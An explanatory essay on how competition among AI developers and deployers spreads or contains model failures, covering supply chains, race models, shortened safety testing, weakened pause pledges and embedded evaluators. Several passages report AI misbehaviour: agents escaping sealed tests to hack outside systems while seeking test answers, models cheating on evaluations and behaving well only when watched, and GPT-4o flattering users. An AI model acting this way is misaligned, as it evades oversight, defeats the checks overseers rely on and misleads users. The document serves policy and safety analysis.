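# How the market for AI products spreads or contains the failures of individual models

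## How does a fault in one AI model turn into harm for many people?

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of data to answer questions, write text and code, or carry out tasks for people. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it, and most businesses that want AI in a product build on another company's model. A bank's chat window, a tutoring program and a hospital's note-taking tool may all use the same model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week and warns that a fault in a shared model can spread to every application that depends on it.

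A model failure is behaviour by a model that causes or enables harm, such as giving false medical advice, flattering a user's delusions, helping with a crime or taking an action that nobody authorised. Companies use safeguards to make failures rarer or less harmful. These include training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring, limiting access and human review. Bengio and colleagues find that no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable, so developers use several together. The damage from the remaining failures depends partly on engineering and partly on commercial pressures, which affect how long a company tests a model, how widely it sells it and how quickly it fixes it.

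### One fault on its way to the user

Suppose that about once in a million uses, a model tells a parent the adult dose of a medicine when the parent asked about a child. The model reaches the parent through the AI supply chain, the line of firms from the company that trained the model to the one that provides the product on the parent's phone.

The developer trains the model and releases it or sells access to it. It knows the training data and its own test results, and it can retrain the model, add filters or hold back the release. But Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' limitations and known failure modes but not how other people will use them. For example, a developer may have tested its model on medical questions without ever learning that a pharmacy chain would offer it to parents.

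Many businesses buy access through a cloud company instead of from the developer, which can hide the fault further. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells models from several developers through a service called Bedrock and runs copies of them in its own accounts. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, developers have no access to those accounts, so they cannot read customers' prompts or the model's replies. However, AWS's *Data retention* page describes a setting under which AWS may keep this data and share it with developers, and some models require this setting. Whether the developer sees the wrong doses may therefore depend on where the customer bought access and on one setting in the customer's account. The cloud company can stop offering the model, but it has little reason to know about children's medicines.

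The pharmacy chain is the deployer, the business or public body that puts a model into a product or process for others. A developer that runs its own chatbot is also a deployer. The deployer writes the model's standing instructions, can have a pharmacist check the answers, and can switch the feature off, but it usually cannot repair the underlying model. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that an update to the base model can introduce new errors into a deployer's product without the deployer knowing or being able to reverse it. Switching suppliers may require retraining, new evaluations and rebuilt software.

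Finally, the parent sees one answer. She can check it, ignore it or complain, but she can see almost nothing of the firms behind it. The child has even less say, and is what Reed and colleagues call a "recipient", a person who experiences an AI's action without any part in producing it.

Reed and colleagues give several reasons why the warning might not reach firms further down the chain. Firms keep what they know to themselves, most likely out of commercial confidentiality. A firm may not realise that it has created a risk. And some risks arise only from the combination of different firms' choices, which no single firm fully sees. For example, the model might normally add a caution about children, but the pharmacy's harmless-looking instruction to keep answers short might remove it. Official guidance has begun to treat the chain as a shared responsibility. According to a summary by the law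 firm Freshfields, the OECD addresses its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) to suppliers of inputs, including cloud companies, as well as to firms that develop, deploy or use AI.

How many copies of a faulty model a developer can repair depends on how it distributed the model. A hosted model runs on servers that belong to the developer or a cloud company, which can change the model or switch it off. Anyone can download, copy and alter an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) notes that nobody has a practical way to roll back access to such a model after discovering a fault. Openness also lets many more people find flaws and publish repaired versions, but these protect only the users of products that adopt them.

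### Counting the harm

A simple account multiplies five quantities:

expected harmful events = *s* × *n* × *r* × *m* × *d*

Here *s* is the chance that the fault gets through testing and into the released model, *n* is the number of uses per day, *r* is the share of uses in which the fault appears, *m* is the share of those appearances that the deployer misses, and *d* is the number of days until someone fixes the fault.

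Suppose the developer has already released the model with the dosing fault, so *s* is 1. People use the model 100 million times a day, and the fault appears once per million uses, which makes 100 wrong doses a day. Deployers catch half of them. The other 50 get through each day, for a total of 500 by the time the fault is repaired ten days later. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic shows how much each factor matters when the others stay the same.

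| Factor changed | From | To | Expected harmful events |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 500 |
| Chance of surviving to release | 100% | 20% | 100 |
| Uses per day | 100 million | 1 billion | 5,000 |
| Share of uses with the fault | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 50 |
| Share the deployer misses | 50% | 10% | 100 |
| Days until repair | 10 | 30 | 1,500 |

Because the factors multiply, improvement in one place can vanish in another. A model that becomes ten times more reliable while its use grows tenfold harms exactly as many people as before. It also makes no difference to the total who does the work: better testing at the developer and better checking at the deployer each bring 500 down to 100 in the table. (With *s* at 20%, the 100 is an average. Any particular release produces either 500 events or none.)

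Even a careful company would probably miss a fault that occurs once in a million questions. If a developer tries 1,000 questions that resemble real use, the chance of seeing the fault is about 0.1%. With a million questions, it is still only about 63%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the developer Anthropic, write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that typical safety tests contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

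To get more out of each test, the researchers estimate the probability that a query produces the bad behaviour, even a very small one, instead of recording only whether the model passed or failed. The highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so the researchers can extrapolate to a deployment far larger than the test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Such forecasts can help a developer decide whether to release a model, but the method assumes that test queries resemble real ones, and the forecasts can shift with the particular test set.

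The factors also depend on one another more than the formula shows. A rarer fault is more likely to survive testing, so *s* tends to be higher when *r* is lower. Heavy use multiplies the harm, but it may also bring complaints sooner and shorten *d*.

Subject to those cautions, a market force *amplifies* a model's failures if it raises one of the five factors and *dampens* them if it lowers one. The same force can do both. For example, a low price puts a model into more products, which raises the uses per day, but the revenue from those extra sales may pay for engineers who repair faults faster. The net effect depends on which factor changes more.

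The count doesn't measure severity, so 500 wrong shop opening hours and 500 wrong doses are the same number. Bengio, by contrast, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The count also doesn't show whether failures happen together. Five hundred errors in one afternoon across every hospital in a region, a pattern called correlated failure, are a different problem from 500 scattered over ten days and many products.

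### Why a company might leave the factors high

A company that had to pay for all the harm from those 500 wrong doses would spend more on testing and faster repair until another dollar spent prevented less than a dollar of harm. In practice, others bear part of the harm and receive part of the benefit of preventing it.

Some of the harm falls on people who neither sold nor bought the product. Economists call this an externality. The usual example is a factory that pollutes a river, where neither the factory nor its customers account for the damage downstream. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI-made intimate images of people who never consented. The customer who makes such an image gets what he wanted from the product, but the victim had no part in the sale. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds some less obvious cases, including an AI agent that acts on information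 planted by an attacker and causes a loss for the business on the other side of the transaction.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes between products that injure their buyers and products that injure strangers. Buyers who know of a danger will pay less for the product or go elsewhere, which gives the seller a commercial reason to take care. That pressure largely disappears when the people injured are strangers, so most of the incentive must come from liability law. Trout works for an AI insurer and argues for an insurance mandate, so he has an interest in this difference being large, but this part of his argument summarises a long economic literature on accidents.

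Buyers often do not know of the danger, and hidden quality distorts a market even when every victim is a customer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars. A buyer who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one will pay only the price of an average one. Owners of sound cars would then get less than their cars are worth, so they withdraw them, which lowers the average quality and then the price. A careful AI developer is in the same position as the owner of a sound car, because it has paid for safety tests that customers cannot see and will not pay for.

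How well this describes AI depends on the failure. Trout thinks the everyday reliability of consumer products is fairly visible, because reviewers and public tests document invented facts and broken code. He is less hopeful about businesses that deploy a model widely, where the consequences are hard to foresee, or about chatbots that slowly reinforce a user's delusions. The wrong dose is also a hard case, because hardly any pharmacy would see a one-in-a-million error in a trial.

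The benefits of safety work also spread, often to firms that did not pay for it, because published methods are cheap to copy. For example, a 2017 paper described reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and companies across the industry have refined the technique since. Trout does not deny that some firms pay for such refinement, but he worries about exploratory research, which is expensive at the start and may end up helping competitors as much as the firm that funded it. Firms in the same industry can also share a reputation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant brought public and regulatory backlash on the whole American nuclear industry, including operators that had nothing to do with it. A firm that cuts corners in such an industry benefits from the trust that others have earned, while they bear part of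 the consequences.

### What the evidence supports so far

Economists call it a market failure when gaps like these leave a market with less safety than its full costs and benefits would justify. Both editions of the *International AI Safety Report* take this possibility seriously. In the 2025 edition, Bengio starts with the industry's costs. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million, while answering one query is believed to cost a few cents, so a company that takes the lead can serve a very large market cheaply and leave the runner-up with little. Companies therefore have an incentive to test less if doing so would secure the lead. That incentive is stronger because they pay for safety now, while the harm it prevents lies in an uncertain future.

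Support for this comes from economic theory and from other industries, such as early commercial aviation, where airlines on thin margins sometimes skimped on safety procedures. Bengio acknowledges that "direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are currently lacking". He also gives the counterargument that a company releasing risky models may lose its users' trust, which could make safety more profitable over a longer period than the race for market share would suggest.

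A year later, Bengio and colleagues list market failures as one of four broad obstacles to managing AI risk, along with gaps in scientific understanding, unequal access to information and weak coordination between institutions. They argue that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a developer which delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. They add that it is still unclear who is legally liable. But they also report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which set out how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Evidence that such practices work outside the companies' own documents is still limited.

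Researchers have modeled underinvestment in AI safety more than they have measured it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a developer that may underinvest because it does not collect the full value of its safety work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) already treats it as familiar that competition leads developers to underinvest in safety. Both papers present mathematical models of how firms would behave under stated assumptions, and neither reports what developers spend.

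## Does competition between developers shorten safety work before release?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how competition might make AI developers careless. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

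### Why a race can reward carelessness

In the model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For companies, *e* could stand for how much of the market the runner-up loses. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

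Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ, and each win taken from a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut adds a risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* × *e*/µ = 1/*n*, so every team settles on

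*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

or on complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. At that point no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, a situation that game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

The result depends on what the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team's lead limits how safe it can be. Its *s* equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The table applies the researchers' formulas with µ set at 2.

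| What the teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Each figure is the chance of disaster, which rises with the number of teams and with how much they lose when a rival wins. It is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. When each team knows only its own capability and µ is high enough, adding teams lowers the chance of disaster, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

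Some of these assumptions fit the present market. Developers publish test scores, so each knows roughly how good its rivals' released models are, and the leads are small. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon was one point behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. In the race model, a front-runner with such a small lead has little room for caution.

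Other assumptions in the race model fit the AI market poorly. The race ends when one team wins, and precautions never help a team win. Real developers release one AI model after another, so a company can recover from a late launch caused by caution, and it can lose customers through carelessness. In the race model, a disaster is also equally bad for every team, while most current failures hurt some people and leave the developer in business. The percentages therefore show whether each factor raises or lowers risk, but they don't estimate the real risk.

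### When companies can afford to be careful

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, extend the argument to companies in a race with no finish line. They assume that the first company to market gains at least a moderate advantage, but concede that this may be false, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and know more about the market.

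They also ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, don't race each other into selling unsafe medicines. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make established industries bear more of the cost of failure. On this view, competition is most dangerous where those forces are weak.

Competition between developers can be modelled as a game in which two companies each choose whether to develop responsibly or cut corners. In an invented example, a company's expected payoff is 8 if both take care, 0 if it alone takes care, 6 if it alone cuts corners, and 3 if both cut corners. If it thinks its rival will take care with probability *p*, then taking care brings 8*p* on average, and cutting corners brings 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*). Taking care is the better choice only when *p* is above 60%. If the reward for being the only one to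 cut corners falls from 6 to 4, the threshold drops to about 43%. If that reward rises to 9, cutting corners is better whatever the rival does.

Askell and colleagues use this game to identify five conditions that make companies more likely to take care: they trust each other more, gain more from shared caution, lose less by being cautious alone, gain less by betraying a cautious rival, and have more to fear if all of them are careless. Close competition makes betrayal more attractive, because saving a little time can change who leads. Repeated dealings encourage caution, because a company can retaliate in the next round if a rival is careless. However, the researchers warn that very rapid progress could make the race more like a single round, with little opportunity to build trust or retaliate.

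### How much time testers get

The best-known evidence of pressure concerns OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving safety testers only days with new models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. According to City AM's summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, some researchers at OpenAI also said that it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety, using automated tools and tests on "near final" models.

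That reply has some merit. Automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks, and a modest update may need less study than GPT-4 did. The range of outside testing also seems to have grown. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, OpenAI named the American and British AI safety institutes and three private testing organisations as partners, and said that outside assessors had examined its o3 model. OpenAI says it arranged external tests of GPT-5 that covered deception, long autonomous tasks, laboratory planning and hacking. But having more testers doesn't mean that each had enough time.

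In July 2026, some evaluators described similar time pressure, saying they now had days instead of weeks to test models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several testers often share one connection to a model, with a usage cap, so they can't run large tests before the release date. Cost is a separate problem. One evaluation company wanted to build a hacking test from unpublished software flaws, but a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

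Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, attributed both the short testing periods and the limited access to the fact that companies let outsiders in voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". METR (2026) disclosed this kind of dependence in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR unusually deep access, including to the model's unedited reasoning, but METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its account. Evaluators in that position may complain less in public than they would like to.

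None of this proves that competition caused the shorter tests. The clearest sign of a commercial motive comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and filed to go public in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic told investors in a draft prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive. TechCentral.ie reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter. A developer that gave every model the six months of testing that GPT-4 had would risk losing much of its income from new models if its rivals did not do the same.

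Safety work also competes for resources inside Anthropic. The draft prospectus describes competing demands for computing power, money and skilled researchers, but it doesn't disclose what the company spends on safety. Anthropic reported in a post that safety work used 6% of the computing power for its AI research during a sample week in July 2026. The share was 12% within the research that AI systems carried out. Figures for one week can't show whether competition has reduced the share.

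### What a shorter test would miss

Less testing raises the chance that a fault survives to release, which is the factor *s* in the count of harmful events (not the safety level *s* in the race model). The size of the increase depends on the fault. Suppose testers can send a model 10,000 realistic questions a day. They can send 70,000 in a week and about 1.8 million in six months. The table shows their chance of seeing a fault at least once.

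| How often the fault appears | One week of tests | Six months of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 uses | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 uses | 50% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million uses | 7% | 83% |
| 1 in 100 million uses | 0.1% | 2% |

Cutting the test to a week mainly increases the risk of missing faults that are neither common nor extremely rare. Testers would find most common faults and miss most extremely rare ones with or without the extra time. At a billion uses a day, a fault that appears once in a million uses would still occur a thousand times daily. Skilled testers find more faults than random sampling would because they look for them deliberately.

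Extra time for testing also has limits. Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is evaluating them. If a model behaves well only under observation, six months of the same observation may reveal no more than a week of it. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic likewise calls a model's possible awareness of testing a "significant limitation" on the company's ability to judge safety.

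Documenting shorter testing is much easier than showing that it hurt anyone. An investigator would need to find a fault that reached users, show that a longer test would have exposed it, and show that the developer shortened the test because of a rival. The reports about OpenAI's testers don't show all three for any particular injury. The excessive flattery that reached users of GPT-4o in 2025 plainly escaped testing, but extra days of the same tests might not have caught it.

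### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers' safety frameworks were supposed to protect safety work from commercial pressure by setting in advance the conditions that would stop a project. Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it removed that commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy, according to the newsletter article *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. It replaced the commitment with a roadmap of nonbinding goals, regular risk reports, outside review in certain cases, and safeguards that it recommends for the whole industry. Another newsletter, Memorandum, describes a new "dual condition": Anthropic would consider a pause only if it led the field and also faced a material risk of catastrophe.

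This condition makes one company's caution depend on its rivals' progress. It would never require a developer in second place to pause, however dangerous its model. It may also be hard to tell who leads when several companies are within a few months of each other. OpenAI made the opposite kind of commitment in 2018, quoted by Askell and colleagues, when it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful project that came close to building highly capable general AI first.

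Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones take the lead. The race model partly supports him. When teams know each other's strength, a larger lead gives the leader more room for caution, so a pause that uses up the lead also uses up that room. But a lead makes the world safer only if the company uses some of it to take precautions. Memorandum adds that every competitor in an arms race can make Kaplan's argument, and if they all do, none of them will slow down.

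In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a new edition of its AI Safety Index, in which seven outside reviewers grade companies on 37 indicators. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

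The grades warrant some caution because several reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, the reviewers relied largely on public documents, and four of the nine companies didn't answer the institute's survey. Mistral also objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. The finding about pause commitments depends less on the reviewers' judgement than the grades do, because anyone can compare an old policy with a new one. It shows that companies now promise less, although a company that weakens a promise it never had to keep may still test just as carefully.

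### Why developers held back in 2026

In the same month, a failure during testing gave developers a reason to slow down. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape their network while looking for the answers to a test. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from supposedly sealed tests and entered outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

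People outside the companies suffered the consequences of these incidents before any release, so more testing before release may not always be safer. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, argued on X that launch day is no longer the important barrier because a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests. Evaluators who share his view want to examine models during training. A developer that rushes to finish a model may now put outsiders at risk even if it tests the model for months before selling it.

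Both companies paused some of their training work after the incidents. OpenAI also delayed parts of the release of GPT-6 Astra by several weeks to build stronger protections, according to the Indian news site Rediff. It had judged Astra the first model to reach the "critical" level for hacking ability in its own framework, and it initially limited the most advanced hacking features to vetted users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "slowing things as needed" for later models. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but held it back at the end of September after poor results in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

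The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a bad test result could still stop a launch at one of the leading developers, so the competitive pressure on that company was not irresistible.

Still, developers kept releasing new models. On the day OpenAI announced Astra's hacking level, Anthropic and Google both launched new models, and Anthropic cut the price of typical work by about a quarter. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. Ten days later his company released Claude Opus 5.5, partly in response to Astra's success, according to Reuters reporting in Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months after it shelved the previous version.

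Anthropic said Amodei's call concerned future models able to automate AI research completely, for which it considers present safeguards inadequate. This position is consistent, but it does not address the commercial race in current models.

The incidents explain the timing of the pauses better than regulation does. American developers had no general legal duty to let outsiders test a model before release, and company leaders did not sign a voluntary safety accord at the White House until the week OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Fear of future rules or lawsuits may still have mattered, and so may the companies' plans to sell shares. The computer scientist Wendy Hall suggested that some of the industry's warnings could be marketing before those sales. Because these pressures overlapped, nobody can isolate the effect of each.

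Competition seems to have affected how long the companies waited more than whether they waited. The incidents also changed the harm carelessness might do to the whole industry. In the preliminary prospectus it made public in October, Anthropic warns investors that a serious accident with any company's advanced AI could damage the industry's reputation and provoke sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The companies had more reason to fear carelessness across the industry, which makes cooperation easier, according to Askell and colleagues.

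### Could developers agree to slow down?

If each company fears being cautious alone, the obvious remedy is to coordinate. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company owns the developer xAI, both endorsed Amodei's September call. But Zvi, who read Anthropic's public filing, reports that the company rules out slowing the frontier by itself and expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over more of the work of building AI. TechCentral.ie quotes Anthropic's warning that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept no such limits.

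Pressure from shareholders can't fully explain this reluctance. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its owners' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and a stated public purpose. Its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters after the share sale, so outside investors could not simply order it to hurry. The pressure comes at least partly from customers who can move to a better model. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* explains Anthropic's further argument that powerful AI is needed to deal with the dangers of AI. If that is right, falling behind would make AI less safe as well as lose the company money, but a company that sells powerful AI also has a financial interest in believing this.

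Any agreement between developers would need a way for each to check that the others were keeping it. Anthropic promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see how long a company tests, what it finds and whether managers act on the results. In the game that Askell and colleagues describe, that would raise *p*, the probability a company assigns to its rival being careful.

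By November the promise had led to several small programmes. Anthropic gave employee-level access to a METR team of six. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, a consultant said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and compared the team with the larger teams of examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic had also chosen the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

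On November 16, OpenAI announced Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as partners in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the partners may receive unfinished models, source code, training data and interviews with staff, depending on the task. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers.

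Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't object merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

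Many safety researchers think OpenAI's new safety programme falls far short of Altman's promise of employee-level access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Zvi agrees, but he welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI hired them voluntarily. OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, which include independent assessment of its safety controls.

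Voluntary schemes like this have a mixed record in other industries. Askell and colleagues compare a safety programme in the American chemical industry with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose penalties. The White House accord has no comparable enforcement, so a company that breaks its promise mainly risks embarrassment.

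Openness may also increase risk, because teams in the race model take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. METR reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, which rivals could take as a reason to hurry. Anthropic removed much of the explanation before publication. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Evaluators might avoid some of the problem by publishing more about safeguards and less about how a company makes progress. However, outsiders need to know how quickly models are improving to judge whether the safeguards are keeping up.

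Antitrust law is another obstacle, because it exists to stop rivals from colluding against their customers, and an agreement to delay releases to improve products could look like collusion. Askell and colleagues offer a partial answer. A price war hurts companies but benefits their customers, so the law has good reason to protect it, but a race to cut safety work can harm customers and people who never use the product. Companies could agree on a minimum amount of safety work and still compete on everything else, including research and price.

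That answer works better for shared testing standards than for a general slowdown, because one of the main ways developers compete is by improving their models quickly. A regulator might also wonder about the companies' motives, since slower releases could ease the pressure on prices whether or not they improved safety. TechCentral.ie cites an estimate that the price of a given amount of AI work at the same level of performance has fallen by 97% since the end of 2024.

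A government could avoid the problem by setting the same requirements for every developer, which would make a private pact unnecessary. Anthropic says that politics must play a larger role once models can automate AI research. But one country's requirements would not apply to some rivals. The Chinese company Moonshot sells its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and an American developer delayed by longer tests would still have to compete with it.

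## Do customers reward safer models?

A business choosing between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 can compare their prices and try both on its own work. If the cheaper model makes more mistakes, the business may decide to pay more for the other, whose developer then earns a return on making it more reliable. But the business will learn little from the trial about rare faults and almost nothing about harm to people it never meets.

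In a hypothetical example, a company uses a chatbot to answer a million enquiries a month. Model A gets 3% of them wrong and model B gets 2% wrong. If each wrong answer costs $5 to correct, model B saves the company $50,000 a month, so the company should be willing to pay up to that much more for B.

Now suppose that once in a million enquiries, a model helps a fraudster steal $100,000 from a stranger. A developer that halves this risk prevents an average of $50,000 of harm a month, the same amount as before. But the company has no financial reason to prefer the safer model unless the victim can make the company pay. It would also struggle to check the developer's claim, because even 10 million test questions might not show which model fails less often.

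Whether competition makes a failure rarer therefore depends on who suffers from it and what the buyer notices.

| Failure | Who bears most of the harm | What the buyer notices | Likely effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent errors or broken code | The buyer | Errors show up in a trial | The failure becomes rarer |
| A very rare wrong dose | The buyer's customers | Hardly anything | Little pressure either way |
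| Flattery | The user | A pleasant answer | The failure may become more common |
| Help with hacking | Strangers | Only the inconvenience of safeguards | Developers may weaken the safeguards |

### When customers want the failure

Car inspections closely resemble the last row of the table. New York State requires regular emissions tests and licenses private garages to do them. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete by charging less. Drivers want their cars to pass, but everyone nearby breathes the pollution.

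In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied whether competition made garages more lenient. They analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. They counted each facility's competitors within 0.2 miles and allowed for differences in neighbourhood and in the cars' age, mileage, make and model.

Each additional competitor was associated with a rise of 0.089 percentage points in the pass rate. Since only 7% of cars failed, that is roughly one failure in 80 turning into a pass. The first competitor seemed to have about three times the average effect. The researchers estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure over the four years if no facility had had a competitor nearby.

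Garages had a good reason to be lenient. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a garage can earn far more from repairs than from an $11 test. The owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, could expect to spend over $2,200 a year on service and repairs.

Pass rates could also be higher near competitors for innocent reasons, so the researchers looked for signs of cheating. Facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, have no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when they had competitors nearby. Competition also had almost no effect on results for cars from 2001 or later, because a stricter rule made it harder to pass them by erasing their stored fault codes. New garages, which had to win customers from established ones, responded to competition about four times as strongly as older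 garages. The effect was close to zero for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

The pattern fits cheating well, but Bennett and colleagues caution that they can't definitively show that competition caused it, because garages choose where to open and busy locations may differ in ways the data don't capture.

An AI developer resembles a lenient garage when it relaxes a model's refusals to please customers who want help with something harmful. But most AI users want nothing harmful, whereas almost every driver wants to pass the test. AI developers can also win customers with lower prices or better models, options that New York's garages did not have. The pressure to be lenient is probably strongest when models refuse to provide something customers value, such as hacking tools or sexual images.

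A company can also cheat without being asked to by its customers. Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that detected when the cars were being tested and changed how they ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fierce competition between carmakers to more such cheating. The researchers compared emissions on the road with the official standards, and measured competition partly by counting the similar cars buyers could choose instead.

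### How user ratings helped to make GPT-4o a flatterer

When a model flatters its users, the customer is also the person at risk. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT in spring 2025, OpenAI added these ratings to the signals it used in training, which made the model more likely to give the kinds of answers users had liked.

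OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why training on user ratings seemed sensible. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the ratings contain useful information. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

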